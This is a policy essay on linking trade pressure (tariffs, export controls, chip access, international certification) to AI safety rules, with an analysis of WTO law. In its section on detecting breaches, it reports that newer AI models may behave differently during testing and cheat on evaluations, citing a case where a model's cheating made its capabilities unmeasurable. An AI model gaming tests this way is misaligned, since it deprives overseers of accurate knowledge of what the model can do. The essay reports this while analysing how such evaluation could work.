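A Section 301 tariff takes months to prepare. The Trade Representative opened the overcapacity investigations in March 2026 and ruled against 14 economies in November (USTR, 2026). It proposed tariffs of 15% on EU goods and up to 20% on Chinese goods (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods and up to 20% on China*, 2026). The EU rate equals the ceiling in the Turnberry deal, which suggests the administration is mainly trying to rebuild its old tariffs on firmer legal ground.

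The slower procedure weakens sudden threats but could make the resulting tariffs last longer, because the administration has to publish its reasons and hear objections first. The ruling did not affect the steel and aluminium tariffs, which may be why American officials kept bringing up steel in their talks with the EU.

The ruling also changed the value of deals countries had already signed. Malaysia accepted the demands in its October 2025 agreement in return for a 19 percent tariff and exemptions for some of its goods. Once the ruling ended the emergency tariffs, Malaysian exporters faced the same temporary 10 percent tariff as competitors in countries that had promised nothing, whether or not Malaysia ratified the agreement.

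Malaysia has not rushed to ratify its trade agreement with the United States. In mid-July 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would assess the agreement and consult members of parliament before deciding, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). For now, the source-code clause and the duty to follow American export controls do not bind Malaysia. Waiting makes sense now that the promised benefit has shrunk, but it is risky because the United States could respond to a refusal with a new tariff under Section 301.

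In return for accepting TRIPS, WTO members received tariff commitments that the United States could not lawfully withdraw at will, which gave them a reason to keep complying. A country that adopted AI safety rules today to escape an American tariff would have a less secure bargain, because a court could strike down the tariff or a president could replace it with another.

### Tariffs over forced labour

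The forced-labour tariffs are a current example of trade linkage. In March 2026 the Trade Representative began investigating whether 59 countries and the EU were failing to ban imports made with forced labour or to enforce existing bans. The notice cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two international conventions as evidence that governments have a general duty regarding forced labour (Dorsey & Whitney, 2026). Hearings began on 28 April, and the tariffs took effect less than three months later.

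An American campaign for AI safety could follow the same steps. The Trade Representative would find that a country let developers release untested models, rule that this burdened American commerce, and impose a tariff until the country passed and enforced a safety law. Governments could earn better terms in the meantime. Malaysia's lower rate under the forced-labour tariffs, for example, depends on reforms it has promised.

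The reward for reform is small, however. The highest and lowest rates differ by 2.5 percentage points, or $25,000 on a $1 million shipment. Even at the lowest rate, the importer pays $100,000. A new customs unit that can trace cotton or palm oil back to the farm would cost the government money every year. If a government expects its exports to face a tariff of at least 10 percent whatever it does, it may prefer to pass a law and not enforce it.

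The timing and rates of the tariffs also suggest that forced labour was not the only motive. The temporary worldwide tariff ran out in July, and the forced-labour tariffs replaced it at 12:01 a.m. on the 24th. They apply almost the same rate to dozens of economies with very different labour records. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant whom Feng interviewed, thinks Section 301 is turning from a tool for trade disputes into a general economic weapon. If other governments believe Washington wants the tariffs more than the reforms, they will have little reason to carry out the reforms.

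The case for an AI tariff would be weaker still. Since 1930, the United States has banned imports made with forced labour, and nearly every country has joined a convention against the practice. No comparable treaty covers frontier AI, and the United States has no binding federal safety rule of its own. If it accused another country of lax AI regulation, that country could reply that the United States was asking for something it did not require at home.

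### Export controls on two frontier models

The most forceful American action over a frontier model relied on trade law but targeted an American company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A June executive order had described government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Conner argues that the system is licensing in practice, largely because of this contrast.

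As a safety tool, an export control has a clear advantage over a tariff because it acts directly on the developer, and in June one worked within days. A tariff hurts a country's exporters in the hope that they will press their government to press a developer.

But it did not give other developers a rule to follow, since the administration still had not published its framework four months later. Foreign customers also lost access to the two models, and their governments had no say. With a minimum standard, both groups would have known in advance what the government required.

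The episode also shows that American leverage over AI goes beyond tariffs. Most countries depend on American companies for frontier models or the chips that run them, and a government may fear losing either more than it fears a tariff of a few percent on its furniture exports. So far the United States has used this power mainly to keep technology from China.

### What the United States and China have agreed

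When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling serious AI incidents. Both governments confirmed this, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give.

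Even a vague channel could be useful. If an AI agent that a Chinese company was testing broke into an American hospital's computers, a quick call might persuade Washington that it was an accident rather than an attack. But the agreement does not require either country to make its developers test their models or report failures. A Board of Trade for selected commercial issues began work in the same week, but published accounts do not indicate that its progress depends on the AI channel.

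Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but added that "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports. The evidence for this agreement is Trump's own account, and the content of the guardrails is unknown. In a speech that day, Trump said he opposed strong regulations meant to "control and suppress" the technology.

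The two governments were also discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and planned to keep a trade truce due to expire in January 2027. BigGo's account doesn't connect the guardrails to the tariff cuts or the truce. In theory, tariff cuts of that size could help secure a modest safety obligation, such as prompt notice of serious incidents. But China would probably want advanced chips more than lower tariffs, and the United States had tightened its restrictions on those chips three days before the meeting.

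The United States and eight partners issued a separate declaration that month, undertaking to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. As reported, the declaration aims to protect AI supply chains from a rival and does not set safety requirements for developers.

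Governments that coordinate on who may buy chips and models could later use the same arrangement to agree on how developers should test the models. But a group formed to limit dependence on China is a poor starting point for rules that China would also have to accept.

### Who could ask for safety rules, and what Congress might change

No major power is now using trade to demand AI safety rules. The EU comes closest, because frontier developers must meet its requirements to sell there. But it has not asked its trading partners to pass AI laws, and it is using much of its bargaining power to defend its existing digital rules. China could offer its domestic system as a model, but it is not known to have asked for foreign AI rules in its trade talks with the United States.

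The United States has the most trade leverage but the least AI safety regulation to export. In the 1980s it demanded that other countries adopt patent and copyright protection that its own companies already had at home and wanted abroad. Today many of its large technology companies want foreign governments to regulate them less. An AI developer bound by strict rules at home might want its foreign competitors to face the same rules, and it could lobby for them as Pfizer and IBM lobbied for intellectual property rules before TRIPS. A developer that has only made a voluntary pledge has much less reason to do so.

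A federal safety law could change these incentives. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The news outlet Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a law that Trump firmly opposed would need many Republican votes.

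Congress could also amend trade law to make a foreign government's failure to regulate frontier AI a ground for action under Section 301, as it did for weak intellectual property protection in 1984. Or it could tell American negotiators to seek AI safety commitments, as it did for intellectual property in 2002. Either change would also require the president's signature or a veto override, and a president who disliked the idea could still open few cases and negotiate slowly.

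Committees can act sooner because they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. They could press the Commerce Department to explain the June order and publish the criteria it applies to new models. Other governments could then at least examine an American standard.

The new majority may not take Europe's side in the dispute over digital rules. Members of both parties complained about the DMA before Trump returned to office, and many states have large technology employers. But Congress could ask the administration to separate the AI Act's safety duties from its other complaints about European digital rules, so that a European fine for skipping a dangerous-capability test would not automatically lead to a tariff on steel.

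## Proposed schemes that tie market access to AI safety

Researchers have designed several schemes that would use trade to spread AI safety rules. The most detailed is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), whose twelve authors include two Microsoft employees. Under this scheme, called jurisdictional certification, an international body would certify countries, rather than companies, based on whether their AI regulation is adequate. Countries that passed could trade freely in AI with one another, while those that failed would lose customers and perhaps access to computer chips.

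### How certification would work

The scheme has six steps, and the last two are optional.

1. Governments agree on minimum standards and set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to maintain them.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The IAIO examines the country's laws and its capacity to apply them, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
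4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries.
5. Members stop exporting AI chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries.
6. The IAIO makes these trade bans part of the standard, so a country must enact them to earn or keep its certificate.

For the second step, Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system. Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and companies that did a lot of training would also need a company licence. Data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need a licence too, and would have to turn away unlicensed developers. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's, so today it would cover many models well behind the frontier. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust it as training methods improve.

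The IAIO would certify countries rather than developers, mainly to protect commercial and military secrets. National regulators would inspect their own countries' developers and the IAIO would deal with the regulators, so foreign officials would have fewer chances to learn how a leading model was made.

The sixth step is meant to stop governments from leaving enforcement to one another. A country that bars a cheap AI service loses access to it, so each government would prefer that others imposed the bans. If every member's law already contains the bans, they apply automatically, and a government that wants to avoid them has to get the rules changed. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch. It could also collapse if a large market left and others followed.

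Many countries could not afford a regulator able to assess frontier models. The IAIO could monitor companies for these countries, which would impose any penalties themselves. This would reduce the lack of regulatory capacity that made it hard for poorer countries to apply TRIPS, but it would also give IAIO staff the kind of influence over national rules that WIPO's trainers had.

Trager and colleagues thought governments could agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a summit. They pointed out that 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization in about a month in 1944. More than three years after the paper appeared, governments have not created an IAIO.

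### Later proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and adds its own, a "conditional AI safety treaty". National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would set a compute threshold and audit every model above it during development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models, which Trager and colleagues leave out.

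Scholefield and colleagues judge trade and the sharing of AI's benefits to be the most promising incentives for joining the treaty, but they include neither in its provisions. They also say that the treaty needs the United States and China to be effective, and trade pressure is least likely to influence those two countries. The proposals they review differ even on the compute threshold, which ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

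Other proposals would use much stronger enforcement because their demands are much stricter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict training and some research. Members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions against a country or company that carried on. MIRI's *Summary* adds that if nothing else worked, they could attack the facilities by cyber or military means.

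*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement with a similar aim that could start without either superpower. Members would restrict imports of AI services from outsiders and control exports of AI hardware and software. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and of its population.

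The population condition is harder to meet. Twenty percent of the world is about 1.6 billion people. Britain, Canada, Japan, Norway and the EU together have only about 700 million, so the coalition would need India or several large developing countries. Those countries would want something in return, as they did in the Uruguay Round.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies admit only verifiably safe AI services and take "digital border measures" against uncertified AI agents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would restrict countries' access to the most advanced chips unless they joined a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how such limits would end, for instance by raising a cap on training compute once members meet an agreed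 condition.

Governments have been more cautious. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention, a broad treaty that sets principles and institutions first. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) also reports that more than 20 countries and the EU called for binding government oversight of frontier models that week. On 9 November nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) promises a common framework for evaluating models and better sharing of incident reports. It contains no trade penalty, and neither the United States nor China signed it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU is interested in a global AI deal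 now that the American midterm elections are over.

| Proposal | What members would do | Trade pressure on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Meet minimum standards for regulating civilian AI | Import bans; optional limits on chips and models |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Audit large models and pause unsafe ones | None in the provisions |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Join a non-proliferation system for advanced chips | Restricted access to those chips |
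| MIRI's draft agreement | Restrict training and some research | Sanctions; asset restrictions |
| Middle-powers agreement | Keep AI research within agreed limits | Import limits and export controls, then rising sanctions |
| Paris Declaration | Cooperate on evaluation and incident reports | None |

Jurisdictional certification is the closest of these to TRIPS because it combines a minimum standard with access to ordinary markets. It also requires much less of a country than a ban on building models would.

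### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues borrow their design from three existing systems. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its regulator fails.

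The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021, after which Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones. Mexico reformed its aviation law and recovered the top rating in September 2023. Penalizing a country can therefore lead it to improve its regulator, at least where its airlines badly want access to the American market, but in this case it took more than two years.

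As evidence that the system works, Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew enormously. These figures measure safety, but they are weak evidence that certification improved it, because aircraft, navigation and pilot training all improved over those 75 years, and ICAO began its present audit programme only in 1999. The year 1944 is also a poor baseline, since the world was at war and ICAO did not yet exist.

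In shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits its member states, and port authorities can detain a ship or refuse it entry if its home country falls short. The ports provide a second check because shipowners can register their vessels in countries with weak supervision, much as an AI developer might move to one. But customs officers cannot physically inspect a foreign AI model the way port inspectors can test the lifeboats on a ship from any country. Trager and colleagues give no safety figures for shipping.

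The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, issues recommendations for fighting money laundering. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere then examine payments from those countries more closely or refuse them, partly because their own regulators may otherwise fine them. According to Trager and colleagues, 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012.

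That is a large change in ten years, but the figure mostly measures whether countries have the recommended laws and institutions. A government could require banks to report suspicious payments and never read the reports. FATF separately assesses how well countries' measures work, scoring them on 11 practical outcomes. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the effect on crime is uncertain.

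Regulating AI safety is probably more like regulating money laundering than aviation. An air crash is public and leaves wreckage that investigators can study, but a skipped safety test leaves nothing for outsiders to find. Certification might therefore lead countries to pass new laws quickly, as TRIPS and later FATF's lists did, without much evidence that those laws make models safer.

The great powers also agree more on aviation than on AI. Trager and colleagues recognise this and suggest that the IAIO might have to be an independent body outside the United Nations. They cite the review by Hoffman's team to support trade-linked enforcement, but that review cannot show that trade penalties would work for safety rules.

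### When a country would gain by joining

A simple sum shows how import bans could persuade a country to join. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a country earns $400 million a year from exports that depend on AI, and that meeting the IAIO's standards would cost it $140 million a year. If it stays out, it loses its sales to members. Joining pays when

*s* × $400 million > $140 million

where *s* is the share of those exports that members buy. The country gains by joining once *s* is above 35 percent. If the IAIO's shared monitoring cuts the cost to $60 million, the threshold falls to 15 percent.

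If a coalition bought a fifth of the country's exports, the country would therefore join at the lower cost but not at the higher one. Each country that joins also increases *s* for those still outside. Cheap monitoring could start a chain of countries joining that would not begin otherwise, so it may be a better investment for the founders than harsher penalties.

The calculation assumes that exporters lose every sale that members block. If they could sell half of those goods elsewhere, the thresholds would double to 70 and 30 percent. The calculation also leaves out the loss to the country from having to stop buying AI from uncertified countries when it joins. If replacing those services cost its companies $50 million a year, the lower threshold would rise from 15 percent to 27.5 percent.

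A country with a large AI industry and a large home market can lose more by joining than by staying out. Safety rules would affect everything its developers sell, while the coalition could block only sales to its own members. Suppose, again for illustration, that the developers earn $200 billion a year, $30 billion of it from members. If the rules cost them 5 percent of revenue, or $10 billion, the country should still join. If the rules delayed new models enough to cost 20 percent, or $40 billion, it would do better to stay out and lose the $30 billion.

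The members would suffer too, by losing access to some of the best models. How much that matters depends on the alternatives. War on the Rocks, an American security publication, argues that sudden American restrictions push foreign customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. A coalition that barred American services could use those models too, but only if it had certified China.

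The calculation also leaves out strategic motives, such as the hope of a military lead. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Certification would formally cover only civilian AI, but delaying a civilian model would also delay any military system that a government builds on it. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* acknowledges that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that believed it was close to a decisive advantage.

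So import bans would most easily bring in countries with no frontier developer. Their membership would still be useful because careless developers would have fewer places to move. It would have little effect on developers already working in the United States and China.

### Products, online services and downloadable models

Trager and colleagues describe narrow and broad versions of the import ban. The narrow version covers "relevant AI products". The broadest would require that any AI used in developing a product was trained in a certified country, which customs officers could hardly enforce. Suppose a carmaker buys brake software from a supplier whose programmers used a model from an uncertified country. The finished code may carry no sign of this, and customs officers would have only the car to inspect.

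Buyers can't tell by looking at a plank whether it came from a well-managed forest, so the Forest Stewardship Council certifies each company that handles the wood on its way to the shop. Under a similar scheme for AI, every supplier would have to record which models it had used, what it had used them for, and where their developers had trained them.

Such records will become harder to keep as AI agents divide up work among themselves. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. One agent finds the company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth coordinates the others and writes the summary. If each ran on a model from a different country, the person who ordered the report might not know which countries were involved. Tomašev and colleagues warn that accountability is difficult to establish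 in large systems of this kind.

A ban limited to AI services and products that contain a working model would be much more practical. The seller of a robot knows or can find out which model controls it, and a government could fine the seller for a false declaration.

Services sold over the internet do not pass through a port, but a government can order internet providers to block them, app stores to remove them and banks to refuse payments for them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes building the checks into payment systems and using cryptographic records to prove where a service came from. Individuals could evade a block by disguising their location, as many people do to watch foreign television. Hospitals and banks are less likely to try, because they sign contracts, keep accounts and have a lot to lose.

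The American export controls of June 2026 showed that such measures can affect more people than they target when a government acts in a hurry. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the developer could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off the affected models for everyone. A ban based on customers' location would be easier to apply than one based on citizenship, and governments could give companies months to prepare.

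Models that anyone can download are the hardest case for these schemes. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can copy, alter and run them on their own computers. There may be no seller to bar from the market or payment to block. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* notes that models with considerable potential for harm are already in circulation, and import rules cannot remove them.

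A certification scheme could still require countries to have open models tested before developers release them. Members could also make the large hosting websites that they can regulate remove models that had failed a test or had never been tested. One of these hosts, Hugging Face, signed the Paris Declaration. But in the declaration, developers only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, and the text stresses the benefits of open models for research. A developer in an uncertified country could publish a model without anyone's permission, and it would be available worldwide within hours.

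### Detecting breaches

Patent owners watch for copying and complain about it, but a skipped safety test may have no visible victim until the model causes harm. Rivals may suspect that a test was skipped but rarely have proof. Employees are the most likely source of evidence, and the governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Those channels would work badly in a country where employees do not trust the authorities.

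Scholefield and colleagues sort the methods for verifying an AI agreement into four groups. From most to least feasible, they are:

1. customs and financial records, which can show who is buying large numbers of chips;
2. remote sensing, such as satellite and infrared images that reveal large data centres;
3. inspections of data centres and developers, either routine or at another country's request;
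4. mechanisms inside the chips that report their location or detect unauthorised use.

The first two groups are available now. Cloud companies could add to them by reporting which customers use enough computing power to train a large model. The fourth group still needs research, and governments might have to replace or modify chips already in use.

These methods suit a limit on the size of training runs because they detect computing power. A minimum safety standard also requires someone to judge whether a developer tested its model properly, which satellites cannot detect. An inspector could read the test reports, but Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's testing institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

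Newer models are also harder to test because they may behave differently during testing or look for ways to cheat. In June 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, reported that an OpenAI model had cheated so much on its tests that METR could not reliably measure its capabilities (Uppsala University, 2026). A small national regulator is unlikely to get a clearer result than specialists with access to the model.

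The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan US bill from July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which surveys this and similar bills, reports that many of them acknowledge a lack of standards for assessing either AI tools or the verifiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that a market for independent private checks does not yet exist.

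Connecticut has gone further and enacted a pilot programme for such organisations, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). The paper argues that certificates matter in other industries when buyers and governments attach consequences to them. Import bans would do that for AI certificates, but they would also make it more profitable to obtain one without deserving it.

The IAIO would also have to judge regulators, and it would need to assess what a country's rules achieve rather than simply compare statutes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 127 prohibitions on AI uses and capabilities, some of them outright bans and others permissions with conditions. Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore use only outright bans. An agreement written in one form does not fit neatly into a legal system that uses the other.

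*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries partly on whether they have signed cooperation agreements on AI, joined investigations with other countries or ruled on foreign AI providers. Most such criteria are about whether a government has acted, so a country could meet them even if its regulator never found a fault. A better test would be to repeat a sample of the regulator's evaluations and see whether the results matched.

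The IAIO's design would make that test difficult. To protect secrets, Trager and colleagues would keep its staff away from the leading developers and have them rely on national regulators. The IAIO would monitor companies directly only where a government asked it to, mostly in countries with small AI industries, so it would have the best information about the places where the danger was lowest. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear inspectorate's rules for handling secret intelligence, such as limiting access to a few trusted staff, but they expect this to reduce the problem without solving it.

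Much of what outsiders know about unsafe development still comes from the companies' own disclosures. Uuk reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Penalizing a whole country would weaken developers' incentive to disclose failures, because one developer's report could put market access at risk for all the country's other exporters. The IAIO could limit this by treating promptly reported failures as evidence that the country's system worked.

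### Chips as leverage

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects that a government can count, and a few companies make the most advanced ones. Withholding them would also hurt countries that sell no AI products abroad but want to train or run models at home.

A supplier has leverage over its customers only while they need new chips. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty that If Anyone Builds It published to accompany a book by two of MIRI's leaders, notes that an AI chip is usually useful for only a few years. A country cut off from new chips today would fall behind gradually. The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips, because a country could join the treaty, build its own factories, then leave and keep making chips for years.

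*Some Simple Economics of AGI* regards chip controls as a temporary measure because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. China's progress gives this view some support. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but Chinese models are close enough to the frontier to compete for American companies' customers. The controls may have slowed China down, but they have not made it accept any safety rule, and the United States has not asked for one in return for lifting them.

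The US government mostly wants friendly countries to buy more American AI. Its agreements with Japan and South Korea provide for joint work to promote exports of AI hardware, models, software and related standards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Exports Included in Agreements with Japan and Korea*. The US could add a safety condition to such sales without creating a new organisation. For example, it could require foreign data centres that buy American chips to refuse customers who train very large models without a licence, as Trager and colleagues propose.

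No coalition could use American chips as leverage against the United States. The Netherlands and Japan, both signatories of the Paris Declaration, make machines that advanced chip factories cannot easily do without. If they withheld new machines and servicing, they could eventually restrict even the American chip supply, but existing factories would keep producing in the meantime. Both countries also depend on the United States for their defence, so it is hard to imagine either of them trying.

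## Whether WTO law would allow AI safety conditions on trade

TRIPS requires WTO members to grant patents on medicines, so a member that refuses breaks WTO rules. No WTO agreement requires members to regulate frontier AI. If a coalition banned AI from countries that an international body had not certified, the coalition would be the side restricting trade and would have to justify the ban under the exceptions in WTO agreements.

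In a short legal appendix to their certification scheme, Trager and colleagues argue that such bans are compatible with trade law on a first reading. That is too confident for the scheme as designed, though a more flexible version would have a reasonable chance of being compatible. According to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, no dispute had yet directly concerned an AI-specific regulation, so the best guides are cases about shrimp, seals, genetically modified crops, gambling and railway transit.

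### Goods, services or both

Suppose country A bans three things from uncertified countries: AI services that customers reach over the internet, robots and other goods that contain a working AI model, and goods merely designed or made with the help of AI. The GATT, the WTO's agreement on goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) have different rules.

*EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine 2024) concludes that AI can be a good or a service. A receptionist robot is a good, while a chatbot that gives advice is a service. Navigation software can be either, since drivers can buy it inside a device or as an app. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* argues that generative AI as a whole cannot sensibly count as a good. That seems right for frontier models, which most customers use online. It is less clear for models that customers download and run themselves,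 because governments have never settled how to classify such digital products.

| What A bans | Main agreements | A's main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Online AI services | GATS | Discrimination between countries, and any promise A made to open the sector |
| Goods containing a model | GATT and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade | The GATT rule against import bans, discrimination, and proof that the ban is necessary |
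| Goods designed or made with AI | GATT, and perhaps the technical barriers agreement | The same, with much weaker evidence of danger |

### Import bans under the GATT

Article XI of the GATT forbids most bans on imports and exports, and Article I requires most-favoured-nation treatment. A's ban on robots from uncertified countries appears to break both. A could reply that the ban is a domestic regulation enforced at the border, since its own robot makers face the same safety rules. Such regulations face a more lenient test under the GATT. This argument would work better for a rule that every robot must pass a test than for one that depends on where a developer trained the model.

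A could also argue that a robot with an untested model is not "like" a robot with a tested one, since the non-discrimination rules protect only like products. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the Appellate Body held that a product's danger to health counts in that comparison. But A would also turn away a robot whose model had passed every test if its developer worked in an uncertified country, so A would almost certainly need an exception.

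### Technical regulations and international standards

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) applies to mandatory rules about the characteristics of goods. These rules must not discriminate, and they must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety. A rule requiring the AI model in a robot to pass certain tests would probably fall under this agreement. A rule about which AI a foreign supplier used to write brake software might not, because the agreement covers production methods only if they are sufficiently connected to the product's characteristics.

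Governments must also base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a safety rule follows an international standard, a panel will presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and the complaining country has to prove otherwise. Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed certifying body, the IAIO, could set such standards.

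The IAIO might not qualify as an international standards body. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, explains that such a body must be open, without discrimination, to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. An organization open only to like-minded governments would not meet that requirement. In the dispute over Australia's plain cigarette packaging, the panel also refused to treat guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty as an international standard, partly because they did not set out product requirements "for common and repeated use". IAIO standards would mostly cover how governments license and inspect developers, rather than set requirements for products such as robots.

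A could instead use standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By late 2024 their joint AI committee had published 31 standards and was working on 36 more. Azevedo notes that these are largely guidelines and leave governments a lot of discretion, so a complainant could argue that A's ban went well beyond the standards.

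### Services commitments and US–Gambling

The rules on services depend partly on what each member has promised. According to the WTO, only 20 percent of members have fully opened the services that use AI most intensively, and another 23 percent have partly opened them. A member that made no promise can keep out all foreign suppliers, but it may not favour some countries over others, because the most-favoured-nation rule applies to nearly all services. A country-by-country certificate is therefore a problem even for a member that made no promise.

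A member that did promise to open a service sector can be bound more broadly than it intended, as US–Gambling shows. Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2003 that American laws stopped its companies from offering online betting. The United States had promised to open "other recreational services" but said it had never meant to include gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body held that the promise covered gambling anyway, and that a complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero. A government's promise from the 1990s to open computer or data-processing services could likewise apply to frontier models today, although nobody had them in mind then.

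A government could try to distinguish a safety standard from a quota. If any foreign developer can enter by passing a test, the test looks like a regulation of quality, whose legality under the GATS depends mainly on whether it is more burdensome than necessary. If a government's lack of a certificate keeps its developers out whatever they do, the rule looks much more like a quota of zero. Sekine thinks even the EU's AI Act, which applies to individual suppliers, could breach the market-access rule and need an exception. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, sees similar risks in the Act's outright bans on some AI systems, such as social scoring systems.

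Article VII of the GATS offers some support for certification. It lets a government recognise licences and certificates from particular countries if it gives other countries an adequate chance to negotiate similar treatment or to show that their own rules should be recognised too. A could build its scheme on this article, but would probably have to let developers from unrecognised countries qualify directly.

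### The exceptions for life, health and public morals

Article XX of the GATT and Article XIV of the GATS allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, or public morals. A government that relies on either article must first show that its measure is necessary for that aim, and then that it does not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or that disguises protectionism.

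To judge necessity, a panel considers how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. It then asks whether A could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure that gave the same protection. Sekine calls this the biggest hurdle for the AI Act. Trager and colleagues expect their import and export controls to meet this requirement as long as they reduce the risks from AI.

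The hard question is whether the controls would reduce those risks. A complainant would propose that A test each foreign model itself. A could answer that some dangers arise during development, before there is a finished model to test, and that only the developer's own government can supervise that stage. This is a good argument for controlling frontier models and the robots that run on them, but it does little to justify banning a chair because its designer consulted an uncertified chatbot, since the ban would not make the chair's users safer.

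The closest precedent is the Shrimp–Turtle case. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from drowning in nets. After India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban, the Appellate Body held in 1998 that a government may sometimes make access to its market depend on another country's policies, even when the condition concerns how goods are produced abroad. It placed the ban within the exception for conserving natural resources, which requires a looser link between a measure and its aim than the exception for protecting human life.

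The United States still lost because of how it applied the law. It effectively required other countries to adopt the American programme, whatever their own conditions. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the complainants. Caribbean and western Atlantic countries got three years to adapt, while the others got about four months. Applicants received no hearing and no written reasons for a refusal. American officials turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat that caught it had used the approved equipment.

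The United States then revised its guidelines. It accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness, offered to negotiate with the Asian countries and admitted some shipments from uncertified countries if the boats had used the equipment. Malaysia challenged the ban again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld it, although the negotiations had not produced an agreement.

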